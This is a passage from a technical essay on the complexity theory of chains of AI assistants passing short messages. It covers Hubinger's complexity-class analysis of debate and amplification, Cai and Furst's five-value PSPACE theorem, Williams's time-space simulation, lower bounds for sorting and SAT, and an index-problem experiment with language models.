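In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Evan Hubinger (2020) used the same kind of simulation to compare ways of training AI systems. He assumes that a human can solve any problem in P and nothing harder, that the human can consult the model during training, and that the model can be arbitrarily powerful. A proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in that class, the human has some strategy under which any model that is optimal for the training objective gives correct answers. A proposal's complexity class therefore describes which problems a person could trust a perfectly trained model to answer, regardless of how much computation the model uses.

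On this scale, a model that imitates a human gets P. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, gets PSPACE, a result Hubinger takes from the original debate paper. For amplification, Hubinger considers an idealised arrangement called HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), in which a person answers a question with help from their own copies, who can consult further copies, and so on. In "weak" HCH, questions and answers are plain text, so a person with polynomial time can handle only polynomially long ones. Hubinger first proved that amplification with weak HCH reaches at least PSPACE.

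His proof is almost the same as the one above for chains. The question contains the original problem, a machine's state and the contents of its tape. The person carries out one step of the machine. If the machine has stopped, the person gives its answer. Otherwise the person asks the model about the new configuration and passes the reply back unchanged. An optimal model answers exactly as the person would with the model's help, so it is right when one step remains and, by induction, when any number remain. Nobody needs to wait for a reply, because each person asks only one question and adds nothing to the answer, so this use of HCH is a plain chain in which the last person's answer is the answer to every question.

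A tree of helpers can do more if people wait for replies and combine them. A reader of the post sketched a proof that weak HCH reaches EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. People ask questions such as "What symbol is in square x at time t?" instead of passing on the whole tape. The answer depends only on a few facts about time t − 1, so the person asks helpers about those, and each helper does the same until the questions reach time 0, where the answers are obvious. Even when t is exponentially large, it has only polynomially many digits, so every question is short. Hubinger agreed that he had understated amplification and revised the rating in a second post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020).

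The tree's added power comes from the people waiting for answers. At time one million, there may be a million people in a row who have each asked a question and still remember why. Together they remember far more than any one of their questions contains. In a chain, everyone before the current assistant has left, so the message has to contain whatever the waiting people would have remembered. If the tree is only polynomially deep, a chain can work through it depth-first, keeping one set of notes for each person on the current path. With forty levels and a thousand words of notes per level, the message is 40,000 words long. If the tree is exponentially deep, these notes no longer fit in a polynomial-length message. Theorists believe but have not proved that EXP is larger than PSPACE. If it is, no chain with polynomial-length messages can always make up for the missing people.

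Hubinger also considers "strong" HCH, in which a message may contain pointers to text of any length. A person can then handle an enormous tape by opening only the part near the scanned square, so amplification can decide every problem that a computer program can decide. A chain gains the same power if its pointers lead to stored text that survives from one assistant to the next, but it then has a tape as well as a message, like Turing's worker.

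One commenter on Hubinger's post found these proofs less convincing than the original one for debate because they simulate Turing machines, and the commenter did not think any of the proposals would really work that way. In the debate proof, the two sides narrow in on the point where they disagree, much as players of the formula game follow one line of play. This resembles the reason people expect debate to reward honesty. But nobody hopes amplification will work by having people update a tape one symbol at a time, as they do in these proofs. Hubinger replied that the proofs are best seen as something like analogies that help people understand how powerful the proposals are in theory.

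The objection applies equally to chains. The PSPACE theorem is still true, but the objection limits its relevance to the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Christiano hoped that people could do hard intellectual work in small pieces while still using their judgement, and a proof that relies on people acting as transistors gives no evidence about whether they can.

Other commenters questioned the assumption that humans can solve everything in P. One pointed out that a person cannot multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P, but can solve a small instance of SAT, which is hard in general. Complexity classes describe how the time or memory a problem requires grows with its size, while people have fixed limits. Another noted that a problem can be in P without anyone knowing a method for solving it. Yudkowsky raised a similar doubt about his one-day agents, who might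 be able to follow the right instructions but never discover them.

### Whether P equals PSPACE

Long chains can solve problems that a single polynomial-time assistant cannot if and only if P ≠ PSPACE, which was still an open question in early December 2026. P is contained in NP, and NP in PSPACE, so a proof that P = PSPACE would also show that P = NP. The 3 December dispatch of Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes P versus NP as open. P ≠ PSPACE is a weaker statement than P ≠ NP, so it might in principle be proved first. The recent proof of the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP doesn't prove it, and Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this result gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

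Most theorists expect that P ≠ PSPACE. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) puts his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%, after lowering it from 97% to 95% when the exponential time hypothesis fell. Since P ≠ NP implies P ≠ PSPACE, he should be at least as confident that P ≠ PSPACE.

Theorists can prove only something much weaker. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time in Square-Root Space*, proved the theorem described in the first section, that any computation of t steps can be redone with memory of about √(t log t). A computation of n<sup>1.9</sup> steps can therefore be redone with memory of about n<sup>0.95</sup> times a small logarithmic factor, and this total is less than n for large inputs. By the space hierarchy theorem, some problem can be solved with memory n but not with that smaller amount, so no machine can solve it in n<sup>1.9</sup> steps. To separate P from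 PSPACE, someone would have to find a problem in PSPACE that cannot be solved in n<sup>k</sup> steps for any fixed k, not just for k below 2.

If P = PSPACE, a single assistant with a larger polynomial budget could replace any of these exponentially long chains. If the classes differ, chains can solve problems that no single assistant can, but for every such problem the number of assistants must grow faster than any polynomial, whatever messages they pass. Such a chain may still be practical for small inputs, just as a fast computer can handle the forty-variable formula, but it soon takes too long as inputs grow.

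## Proofs: five possible messages are enough if each assistant knows its position

A chain can decide every problem in PSPACE even if each message is one of just five values, which takes less than three bits. Cai and Furst (1991) proved this in *PSPACE Survives Constant-Width Bottlenecks* for chains in which every assistant can re-read the input, works for polynomial time and knows its own step number. The chains in the previous section passed on a machine's entire memory, so their messages grew with the problem. Here the message size is fixed, although the chain still has to be exponentially long.

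Complexity theorists studied such chains, which they call serializable computations, long before the dispute over amplification. *An Introduction to Query Order* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Hempel, 1997) describes the aim as learning whether a problem can be broken into many simple tasks that pass on very little information. The version in *Branching-time model checking of one-counter processes* has 2<sup>p(n)</sup> stages for some polynomial p, each with a p(n)-bit number.

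A bottleneck machine is the same model viewed as a single computer. The *SFk* entry in Complexity Zoo, an online catalogue of complexity classes, describes a Turing machine that repeatedly works for polynomial time and then erases its tape, except for one "safe storage" cell that can hold one of k values. A counter records how many times this has happened. SF<sub>k</sub> is the class of problems such machines can solve, so Cai and Furst's theorem is SF<sub>5</sub> = PSPACE.

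In the wedding problem from the first section, the notes had to contain a seating plan of about 100 bits. If the assistants know their step numbers, each can read a plan from its own number instead. Written in base 3 with fifty digits, the number has one digit for each guest's table. Each assistant checks its plan, and the message needs only one bit to record whether any plan has worked so far.

Quantified formulas are harder because the answer depends on results at many levels. The search in the previous section kept up to two bits of notes for every variable. With only five possible messages, the chain has to combine these results without storing them separately.

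### True and false as permutations

The proof in *A Generalized Quantifier Concept in Computational Complexity Theory* begins with a tree of true and false values. For a quantified formula, this is the search tree from the previous section, with each leaf marked true or false. Each ∃ variable combines two branches with OR, and each ∀ variable combines them with AND. A single kind of gate, NOR, can replace both. NOR is true when both of its inputs are false, and false otherwise. The replacement at most doubles the depth of the tree, and often adds nothing. For ∀y ∃x (x = y), the tree is

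NOR(NOR(A, B), NOR(C, D))

where A and B are the leaves with y = 0, and C and D are the leaves with y = 1. A and D are true because x equals y there. Both inner gates are therefore false, and the outer gate is true.

A permutation of five objects in five numbered places is a rule for rearranging them. The permutation written (1 2 4 3 5) moves the object in place 1 to place 2, the one in 2 to 4, the one in 4 to 3, the one in 3 to 5, and the one in 5 to 1. Objects in unlisted places stay where they are. The proof represents "false" as the permutation that moves nothing, and "true" as t = (1 2 3 4 5), which moves each object to the next place and the one in place 5 to place 1.

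If u and v are the permutations for a gate's two inputs, this product gives the permutation for NOR(u, v):

I b u u u u c v v v v d u e v f

Here I is the identity permutation, and the other constants are b = (2 3)(4 5), c = (1 2 4 3 5), d = (2 4 3), e = (3 4 5) and f = (1 5 2). There are sixteen permutations in all, applied from left to right.

When both inputs are false, u and v move nothing, so only b, c, d, e and f matter. The table follows each object through them:

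| Starts in place | After b | After c | After d | After e | After f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Every object ends one place further on, except the last, which ends at place 1. This rearrangement is t, the code for "true", which is the correct value of NOR when both inputs are false.

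If either input is true, every object should return to its starting place. Suppose u is true and v is false. Moving forward four places out of five is the same as moving back one, so the four copies of u together undo one turn of t. The object in place 1 stays there under b, goes back to 5, moves to 1 under c, stays there under d, moves to 2 under the last u, stays there under e, and returns to 1 under f. The other four objects also return to their starting places, and the same kind of check confirms the remaining two rows of the NOR table.

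### From one gate to a whole tree

The product for a gate is always either t or the permutation that moves nothing, so it can serve as u or v in the gate above. Wherever u appears in the upper gate's product, the chain carries out the lower gate's entire product. Repeating this down to the leaves turns the tree into one long list of permutations, each of which is either fixed or depends on the value of a single leaf.

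Each assistant uses its step number to find which permutation in this list it should apply. Written in base 16, the number has one digit, from 0 to 15, for each level of the tree. A 12 at the top level means the last u in the outer gate's product, so the assistant goes down the left branch and reads the next digit. If that is a 3, it also means a copy of u, and in the two-level tree above the assistant has reached leaf A. There x and y are both 0, so the assistant finds that x = y and applies t.

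Some step numbers don't code a valid path. For example, a first digit of 1 means the constant b, which has no branches below it, yet sixteen step numbers begin with 1. One of those sixteen assistants applies b, and the other fifteen pass on the message unchanged. Every other assistant whose number doesn't code a valid path also passes on the message unchanged, so the extra steps don't affect the result.

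In this proof, the message is the complete product so far, which takes seven bits because five objects have 120 possible arrangements. However, following one object is enough. The chain starts with the message "1", and each assistant moves the object from the place in the message to wherever its own permutation sends it. If the whole product is t, the object ends in place 2, and the answer is yes. If the product moves nothing, the object ends in place 1, and the answer is no. There are only five places, so there are five possible messages.

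A machine with polynomial memory can follow the same list, so these chains solve nothing outside PSPACE.

### Barrington's theorem and the cost of five values

The permutation coding comes from a slightly earlier theorem about much smaller computations. In *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, Barrington (1986) studied programs made of a fixed list of instructions. Each instruction reads one input bit and, depending on its value, changes a memory that has only a few possible values. Three years earlier, four theorists had conjectured that no such program of polynomial length could tell whether most of its input bits are 1. The task seems to require counting the 1s, and a memory with five values can't hold a large count.

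Barrington explained the intuition with a chimpanzee that knows a fixed set of symbols and can't count. It looks at black and white squares one at a time and follows a tape of instructions such as "if the state is a and the square is black, change the state to b". Barrington proved that five symbols and a tape of polynomial length are enough for the chimpanzee to find out whether most squares are black, even though this seems impossible unless the tape goes through every possible pattern. More generally, such programs can solve exactly the problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve, if each gate has at most two inputs.

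Barrington's own construction is shorter than the one with sixteen permutations. It relies on the order of permutations mattering. For an AND gate, the program carries out a permutation g if the left input is true, then h if the right input is true, then undoes g if the left input is true, and then undoes h if the right input is true. If the left input is false, neither g nor its reversal happens, so h and its reversal cancel. Likewise, if the right input is false, g and its reversal cancel. But if both inputs are true, the four permutations don't cancel. With g = (1 2 3 4 5) and h = (1 3 5 4 2), they leave (1 3 2 5 4), which also moves all five objects round in a single cycle. Relabelling the places turns it into any other such cycle, so the program can use it in the next gate. NOT gates add no instructions, and OR follows from AND and NOT. Each level of the circuit makes the program at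 most four times longer, so a circuit of depth d needs at most 4<sup>d</sup> instructions.

When d is about log n, 4<sup>d</sup> is polynomial. The trees for PSPACE problems have polynomial depth, so the same method gives an exponentially long chain. The table compares the methods for a tree of depth 10, which has 1,024 leaves, if each step takes ten minutes:

| Method | Message | Clock | Steps | Time |
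|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search with notes | about 20 bits | none | 1,024 | 1 week |
| Barrington's construction | 5 values | 20 bits | up to 1,048,576 | 20 years |
| Sixteen permutations per gate | 5 values | 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 21 million years |

At most of the steps in the last row, the assistant just passes on the message, because only about 17 billion of the 1.1 trillion step numbers encode a valid path. Barrington's construction roughly squares the number of steps in the ordinary search, so the forty-variable formula in the previous section goes from about 10<sup>12</sup> steps to about 10<sup>24</sup>. These figures come from particular constructions and don't prove that five-value chains must be this long.

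### What the clock contributes

Without a clock, the theorem fails unless P = PSPACE, because a deterministic chain with five possible messages starts repeating itself within five steps and so solves only problems in P.

In the permutation chain, an assistant who receives "4" can't tell from the message alone whether to apply b, apply c or check a leaf. The assistant also needs the step number, which has to be stored somewhere. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a computer with less than three bits of memory in total can solve PSPACE problems. The step number and the message together take up about as much memory as the notes in an ordinary search.

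The clock gives each assistant its position but no information about earlier results, so it doesn't serve as an extra message. The step numbers depend only on the length of the input, so someone could print them all on cards before seeing the problem. An assistant can learn about its predecessors' work only from the message it receives, which has five possible values.

Five theorists, including Vollmer, who wrote the survey, showed in 1993 that if each assistant knows its step number, it can be much weaker than a polynomial-time machine. It can be a circuit with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates, which can't tell whether the number of 1s in its input is odd. This circuit can't follow a machine's computation from its starting point. Instead, the step number encodes a complete record of a possible computation, with every configuration written out, and the circuit only checks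 that each configuration follows from the one before.

This makes the chain longer still. *Branching-time model checking of one-counter processes* gives a version in which the record of a computation with 100 moves contains 10,301 symbols. Even at one bit per symbol, the clock would need more than 10,000 bits, and the chain more than 2<sup>10,000</sup> steps. At nearly all of these steps, the assistant would find that its number isn't a valid record and pass the message on unchanged.

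The same paper uses serializability to study programs whose only unbounded memory is a single counter. It proves that checking one fixed property of such programs is already as hard as any problem in PSPACE. In the proof, the counter acts as the clock, and the program's few internal states act as the message.

### Fewer than five values

With one possible message, the last assistant learns nothing from the others, so the chain can only solve problems in P. Complexity Zoo notes that SF<sub>2</sub>, the class for two possible messages, contains NP, because each assistant can use its step number as a candidate solution, as in the wedding example. SF<sub>2</sub> also contains the problems of deciding whether the number of solutions is odd, because each assistant that finds a solution can flip the bit.

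One bit is limiting because an assistant can only keep it, flip it, set it to 0 or set it to 1. Setting the bit erases the effect of all earlier assistants, so the final answer depends only on the last value set and whether the number of flips after that is odd or even. A two-value chain can answer any question that polynomial-time assistants can put in this form, but nobody knows how to do this for every PSPACE problem.

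With three or four values, permutations become useful, but Barrington's method works only for a limited number of levels of AND gates. It needs two permutations that don't cancel when the program applies them and then undoes them in the same order. With three values, this always leaves a rotation. Any two rotations of three values cancel, so the program can handle one level but not a second. With four values, it can handle two levels but not a third. With five, the result can be another cycle of all five values, so the method works for any number of levels.

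Mathematicians call a group of permutations solvable if this process always ends. The group of all permutations of three or four objects is solvable, but the group for five isn't. According to *A Generalized Quantifier Concept in Computational Complexity Theory*, the known power of such chains depends on whether the ways of changing the message include a non-solvable group. If they do, the chains can solve every problem in PSPACE. If not, they can solve only problems in a hierarchy built from NP and from questions about whether the number of solutions is divisible by a fixed number.

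Every problem in SF<sub>4</sub> can be solved with coin tosses and five layers of counting questions, which alternate between divisibility by 2 and divisibility by 3. Complexity Zoo credits this tighter limit to two papers from the 1990s. One of them, by Ulrich Hertrampf, also exactly described certain bottleneck classes that, according to Hemaspaandra and colleagues, "had long eluded crisp characterization".

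None of this proves that four values are too few. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ PSPACE, because if P = PSPACE, a single assistant could solve every PSPACE problem alone. Barrington left a similar question open for the smaller programs. The method fails with permutations of four objects, but Barrington could not prove that every other method does.

### What remains of the bandwidth objection

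Cai and Furst's theorem shows that short messages alone don't limit what a chain can compute. If the assistants can re-read the problem and know their positions, and the chain may be exponentially long, they can solve the same kinds of problems with three-bit messages as with million-page ones. The bandwidth objection therefore needs another basis, such as the time the chain takes, material that only one assistant sees, or the assistants' lack of understanding.

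The theorem doesn't support the hope that assistants will build on one another's ideas. In the permutation chain, each assistant's permutation depends only on the input and the step number, so all the assistants could work theirs out at the same time, without any messages. A clerk could then collect the permutations and use them in turn to move a single object from place to place. No assistant needs a partial result from anyone else to do its own work, so the question of how to catch up with earlier thinking never arises. Like Barrington's chimpanzee, the assistants mechanically follow a rule, and any insight lies in that rule.

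A single mistake can also make the chain fail. A permutation always sends different places to different places, so if one assistant passes on the wrong place and everyone else follows the rule, the object ends in the wrong place. Later assistants can't notice the mistake, because all five messages are possible at almost any point. If assistants made one mistake in a billion steps, the chain of 1.1 trillion steps would contain about 1,100 mistakes, and its answer would be useless. People and language models make mistakes far more often than that. To catch mistakes, the assistants would need either longer messages that include something to check, or many repetitions of the same steps.

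## Proofs on running time: what short messages cost when the input can be re-read

The PSPACE theorems allow a chain to run for exponentially many steps. In practice a chain has to finish, so its total work is limited as well as the length of its messages. Theorists have shown that any long computation can be done with far less memory than they once thought possible, but the known method takes impractically long. For sorting, they know almost exactly how much extra work is needed when memory is limited.

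### Two limits at once

A single machine that simulates a chain of T assistants, each limited to b operations, does about T × b operations and reuses the same memory for every assistant. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) defines machines that, on inputs of length n, always stop within t(n) steps and use at most s(n) squares of memory. TIMESPACE[t, s] is the class of problems these machines can solve. As before, a re-readable input doesn't count towards s.

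The same machine has to meet both the time limit and the memory limit. For example, a clerk with plenty of paper can sort a million numbers quickly. A clerk with room for only one or two numbers can also sort them, by going through the list repeatedly and picking out the next smallest each time. Neither method shows that sorting can be done in little time and little memory together.

### Williams's simulation

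Williams's theorem concerns multitape Turing machines, which have a fixed number of tapes, each with its own reading head. Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant showed in 1975 that any run of t steps on such a machine can be simulated using about t/log t memory. This was the best known general method for fifty years, until Williams reduced the memory to about √(t log t), regardless of how the original machine uses its tapes.

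For a run of a trillion steps, the original machine may fill about a trillion squares. The 1975 method needs about 25 billion, and Williams's needs about 6.3 million. If each square holds one bit, these amounts come to 125 gigabytes, 3 gigabytes and 0.8 megabytes. These figures ignore constant factors.

The proof divides the run into blocks of b steps and each tape into stretches of b squares. An older lemma lets Williams assume that a head moves from one stretch to the next only at the end of a block. Recomputing a block therefore requires only the machine's state at the end of the previous block and, for each tape, the contents of the current stretch after the machine last used it. For example, recomputing block 9 might require the final state of block 8 and the contents of a stretch last used in block 4.

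These dependencies form a tree, with the last block at the root, the blocks it depends on just below it, and so on down to the input and the blank tape. If blocks 7 and 9 both depend on block 4, then block 4 appears in the tree twice, and so does everything below it. The tree is far too big to store, but the algorithm only has to store the path from the root to its current node.

The algorithm starts without a record of which stretches each head will visit, so it tries every possible list of moves. A few bits per block are enough to describe all the dependencies, because at the end of each block a head either stays in the same stretch or moves one stretch to the left or right. If a block's heads don't move as listed, the block returns "fail", which passes up the tree to the root.

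It remains to evaluate the tree without using much memory. An ordinary depth-first search stores results of b bits at each of about t/b levels, which adds up to t bits, so all the cutting has gained nothing. James Cook and Ian Mertz found a method in 2024 that uses the same few b-bit registers at every level, and keeps only about log b bits of separate notes for each. The total is roughly

b + (t/b) log b

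and this is smallest when b is about √(t log t). For a trillion steps, there are about 158,000 blocks of 6.3 million steps each. At 23 bits per level, the notes take about 3.6 million bits.

### Computing with memory that is already full

When the Cook–Mertz method starts on a lower level, its registers still contain data from the levels above. It adds new values to the old ones and arranges the arithmetic so that the old ones cancel.

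Multiplication is the simplest case. Suppose that two registers hold 5 and 7, left over from unfinished work, and that the product of two new values, 2 and 3, should go into a third register. The algorithm can add either new value to a register, or subtract it again, by running the computation that produces it. It collects four products in the third register:

(5 + 2)(7 + 3) − (5 + 2) × 7 − 5 × (7 + 3) + 5 × 7 = 70 − 49 − 50 + 35 = 6

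The answer is 2 × 3, whatever the registers held at the start. After the algorithm subtracts the new values, the registers hold 5 and 7 again and the work above can continue. The algorithm needed no fresh space for the new values, but it had to compute each of them twice, once to add it and once to subtract it. Barrington's construction for AND gates follows the same pattern of doing two things and then undoing both.

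For other functions, the method first writes the function as a polynomial P. If x stands for the old contents of the registers and v for the new values, then

P(ωx + v) + P(ω²x + v) + … + P(ω<sup>m</sup>x + v) = P(v)

The arithmetic here uses a finite number system where 1 + 1 = 0. ω is a number whose first m powers are all different and whose m-th power is 1, and P must have degree less than m. Everything involving x cancels in the sum, but each child in the tree now has to be computed 2m times.

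Theorists call this catalytic computing because the old data, like a chemical catalyst, takes part in the work and comes out unchanged. They had introduced the tree evaluation problem hoping to prove that it needs a lot of memory. Williams thinks it was lucky that Cook and Mertz came first. If he had found his reduction earlier, he writes, people would probably have taken it as a sign that tree evaluation couldn't be improved, since an improvement would also have beaten the 1975 simulation.

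### The price in recomputation

*Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors* (Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan, 2026) gives the running time of Williams's simulation of a t-step run as 2 to the power O(√(t log t)). If the hidden constant were 1, simulating a trillion-step run would take a number of steps that is 1.9 million digits long. Simulating a 100-step run would take nearly 60 million steps and reduce the memory from 100 squares to about 26.

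Part of this time comes from computing every child many times, and the repetitions multiply from level to level. Another part comes from evaluating each block's polynomial at points that don't correspond to any real tape contents. This takes about 2<sup>b</sup> time for a block of b steps, although simulating the block directly is quick. Williams asks whether a method could save less memory with a much smaller increase in running time. He sees these polynomials as the main difficulty.

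Henzinger and colleagues reduce the time to 2 to the power O(√t) and the ordinary memory to O(√t). Their method also needs a borrowed tape longer than all the memory the original run could have used. The tape may be full of other data, as long as the algorithm restores that data at the end. In a chain, the tape would have to travel with the message.

For chains, the theorem is most relevant to the "wide" state in the 2018 discussion. Christiano suggested that a worker who needs something from another branch could have that whole branch recomputed. Williams's simulation does this throughout a computation, so that recomputation replaces nearly all the storage a long run would otherwise need. A message can therefore be much shorter than the notes it replaces. But with known methods, Christiano's "more labour" becomes exponential, so anyone running a real chain would do better to pass on the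 notes.

Recomputation also relies on getting the same result each time. Williams's machines are deterministic, but people and language models often give a different answer on the second attempt, which may not fit with work that relied on the first. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)*, explains that a machine with coin tosses would have to see the same coins at every recomputation. His simulation avoids this by counting the coin sequences that lead to "yes", but it saves much less memory, using about t/√(log t) squares, or some 160 billion for a trillion steps. He also shows that no exact counting method can do better by a polynomial factor unless a weaker version of the exponential time hypothesis is false.

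### Circuits and other machines

A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes one bit from two earlier bits. It is a good model of a project divided up in advance. For example, a list on the wall might set out a million yes-or-no tasks, each using the answers to two earlier ones. If the assistants can re-read the list, how many answers must they pass on?

Williams's theorem applies to circuits because a multitape machine can evaluate them quickly. For s gates, it gives a memory bound of about √s (log s)<sup>3/2</sup>, or 89,000 bits for the million tasks. In *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation*, Shalunov (2025) works with the circuit directly and reduces the bound to about √(s log s), or 4,500 bits.

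Shalunov groups the gates, in order, into blocks of b. The wires into one block can come from as many as 2b different blocks, so a node in the tree may have a huge number of children. This grouping alone needs about s<sup>2/3</sup> bits of memory, ignoring logarithmic factors, or 10,000 bits in the example. To use less memory, Shalunov bundles the wires into "cables". A cable runs back past the earlier blocks and collects each wire at the block where it begins, with extra gates along the way that repeat their input. Each block then depends on only two others. This method again saves memory by recomputing answers, so a chain that used it with 4,500-bit messages could need something like 2<sup>4,500</sup> steps.

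An ordinary computer, like a language model that can open any file in a folder, is closer to a random-access machine, which can jump to any place in its memory in one step. Williams's proof covers these machines if the places they will look up can be worked out in advance, but not in general, because one block of steps may use data from a great many earlier blocks. Henzinger and colleagues report that an OpenAI manuscript from 2026 gives the first simulation of general random-access machines that saves a polynomial factor. This result follows from OpenAI's improvement to the single-tape bound, which had been √t since 1968.

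The table gives the memory needed to redo t steps on several kinds of machine:

| Machine | Memory | For t = 10<sup>12</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| One tape | t<sup>2/5</sup> × a power of log t | 63,000 × a power of 40 |
| Several tapes | √(t log t) | 6.3 million |
| Several two-dimensional sheets | (t log t)<sup>2/3</sup> | 1.2 billion |
| Random access | t<sup>4/5</sup> × a power of log t | 4 billion × a power of 40 |
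| Several tapes and coin tosses | t/√(log t) | 160 billion |

The unspecified powers matter at this size. A factor of 40² would already wipe out the saving for random access.

For machines with several tapes, √(t log t) was still the record when Ben Daniel wrote in November 2026. A preprint had claimed √t, but its author acknowledged an error and withdrew it in January, according to *Improve TIME[t] ⊆ SPACE[sqrt(t log t)]*, a web page that tracks the problem. A method for evaluating trees in logarithmic memory would be enough to reach √t and would reduce the 6.3 million to a million. *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* (2026) comes close, using logarithmic ordinary memory and slightly more than logarithmic borrowed memory. In *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity*, Williams (2026) announces further extensions beyond multitape machines, in joint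 work with Danil Sibgatullin that has yet to appear.

### The cost of sorting with short messages

These simulations all show that a small memory is enough, given time. Proofs that a small memory makes a problem slower are rarer, and the best-known ones concern sorting. In 1982 Allan Borodin and Stephen Cook proved that when a machine sorts n numbers, its time multiplied by its memory is at least of order n²/log n. Paul Beame improved this bound to order n² in 1991.

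Both results hold for branching programs, a very powerful model in which a machine can look up any number on the list at each step and do any amount of calculation without adding to the running time. The bounds therefore also cover Turing machines, ordinary computers and people. The sorted list doesn't count as memory. In a chain, the assistants would put finished numbers in a tray that none of them can look at again.

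For a list of a million numbers, n² is 10<sup>12</sup>. With 8,000 bits of memory (about a thousand typed characters), Beame's bound gives 125 million look-ups, or 125 readings of the whole list, while Borodin and Cook's gives about six readings. These figures ignore constant factors, but a rough version of Beame's argument gives an actual minimum for a chain.

Beame considered an easier task, listing the numbers that occur exactly once. If the input is a million random numbers between 1 and a million, about 368,000 of them will occur once. Suppose the chain's assistants put some numbers in the tray while reading half of the list. Each of these numbers is correct only if it doesn't appear in the half they haven't read, and the chance of this is about 61%. The chance that k such numbers are all correct is at most about 0.61<sup>k</sup>.

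The assistants' starting message can raise their chance of success by a factor of at most 2<sup>8,000</sup>, because there are only 2<sup>8,000</sup> possible messages. This is enough for about 11,000 correct numbers. To list all 368,000, the chain needs at least 33 such stretches of assistants, or about 17 readings of the list. Sorting takes at least as much reading, because it puts equal numbers next to each other, and an assistant can then easily pick out the ones that occur once.

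This argument holds however much scratch paper the assistants use, and even if they have a clock. It only requires that each assistant reads a small part of the list. If each reads 10,000 numbers, reading the list once takes 100 assistants, but the chain needs at least about 1,700.

A simple chain does much worse than this minimum. An 8,000-bit message has room for about 400 numbers, so the assistants can find the 400 smallest, put them in the tray, and go back for the next 400. That takes 2,500 readings, or 250,000 assistants. In 1998, Jakob Pagter and Theis Rauhe found a faster method that matches Beame's bound up to a constant factor over almost the whole range of memory sizes. Halving the message therefore roughly doubles the work of sorting, which is far less than the exponential increase in Williams's simulation.

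### Satisfiability with very little memory

Beame's argument depends on the length of the output. SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true, has a one-bit answer, and theorists have proved much less about it. Fortnow, Lipton, van Melkebeek and Viglas showed in 2005 that for any c below the golden ratio, about 1.618, there is some d > 0 such that no deterministic random-access machine solves SAT in n<sup>c</sup> steps with n<sup>d</sup> memory. In 2007 Williams raised the time exponent to about 1.80 for machines whose memory grows more slowly than any positive power of n.

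The proofs rely on the machine's small memory. If a run of t steps uses little memory, a list of its configurations at √t evenly spaced moments is short. The run is correct if each configuration leads to the next, and checking the gap between two neighbours takes only √t steps. As a quantified formula, the condition is that there is a list of configurations (∃) such that every gap (∀) is correct. Two quantifiers thus reduce the checking time from t steps to about √t.

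If SAT could be solved in n<sup>c</sup> steps with very little memory, an algorithm could also remove quantifiers, and each removal would raise the running time only to the power c. Removing both quantifiers from an n-step computation that has two would give n<sup>c²</sup> steps, and the list of configurations would bring this down to n<sup>c²/2</sup>. If c is less than √2, about 1.41, the result would be faster than the original computation, which a relative of the space hierarchy theorem rules out. The later proofs combine the same two moves in more elaborate ways, but Buss and Williams showed in 2012 that no such combination can push the bound on c beyond 1.80.

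For a formula of a million symbols, n<sup>1.8</sup> is about 63 billion steps, or 63,000 readings of the formula, again ignoring constant factors. A chain with very short messages and little scratch paper could do that much work and still be unable to solve hard formulas. If P ≠ NP, as most theorists believe, SAT takes more than polynomial time even with longer messages and unlimited memory.

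## Proofs on lost information: what short messages cost when the input is seen once

The proofs so far assume that every assistant can reread the problem. In many real tasks, an assistant may see an experiment, a conversation or a page of a document that later assistants can't consult. Whatever its message leaves out is then lost, and adding more assistants can't recover it. For some tasks, theorists can calculate how long the messages must be.

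### A question that comes later

Suppose again that the first wedding worker takes the sheet home, and someone later asks the last worker whether guests 12 and 37 may sit together. The first worker didn't know which pair the question would be about, so the note has to cover all 1,225 pairs.

In the index problem, one party holds a string of n bits and sends a single message to a second party, who must then give the bit at a position that the first party didn't know in advance. If the second party must always be right, the message needs at least n bits. With fewer bits, there are fewer possible messages than strings, so two different strings must lead to the same message. The second party then gives the same answer for both strings at a position where they differ, and one of those answers is wrong.

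Allowing mistakes makes the message shorter, but it still has to grow in proportion to n. If the second party may be wrong with probability ε at each position, where ε is at most one half, the message length s must satisfy

s ≥ (1 − H(ε)) n

where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). This is the uncertainty, in bits, about a yes-or-no answer that is wrong with probability ε. To prove the bound, choose the string at random, so that the second party starts with n bits of uncertainty. After the message, at most H(ε) bits remain for each position, or nH(ε) in total. The message must have removed the rest, and s bits can remove at most s bits of uncertainty. The wedding note therefore needs about 1,126 bits if 1% of answers may be wrong, 650 for 10% and 231 for 25%.

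A conversation would take far fewer bits. The last worker could ask the first about a particular pair in 11 bits and get the answer in one. This isn't possible in a chain because the first worker has already left.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate*, ran the index problem with language models. One model had an error code, and another had a manual giving a yes-or-no decision for each of 16 or 64 codes. They could exchange at most 64 tokens (words or parts of words). Two versions of Qwen3.5 each answered all 100 cases correctly when the model with the code asked first, but only 74 when the model with the manual instead sent as many entries as would fit. A more compact format removed the difference, because the whole manual then fitted into 64 tokens.

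With 1,024 codes, the compact manual fitted into 256 tokens, but the larger Qwen model answered correctly in only 22 of 25 cases. It got all 25 right after Chu and Shen raised its reasoning allowance from about 4,000 to 33,000 tokens. So a model can need a lot of reasoning to use even a complete message.

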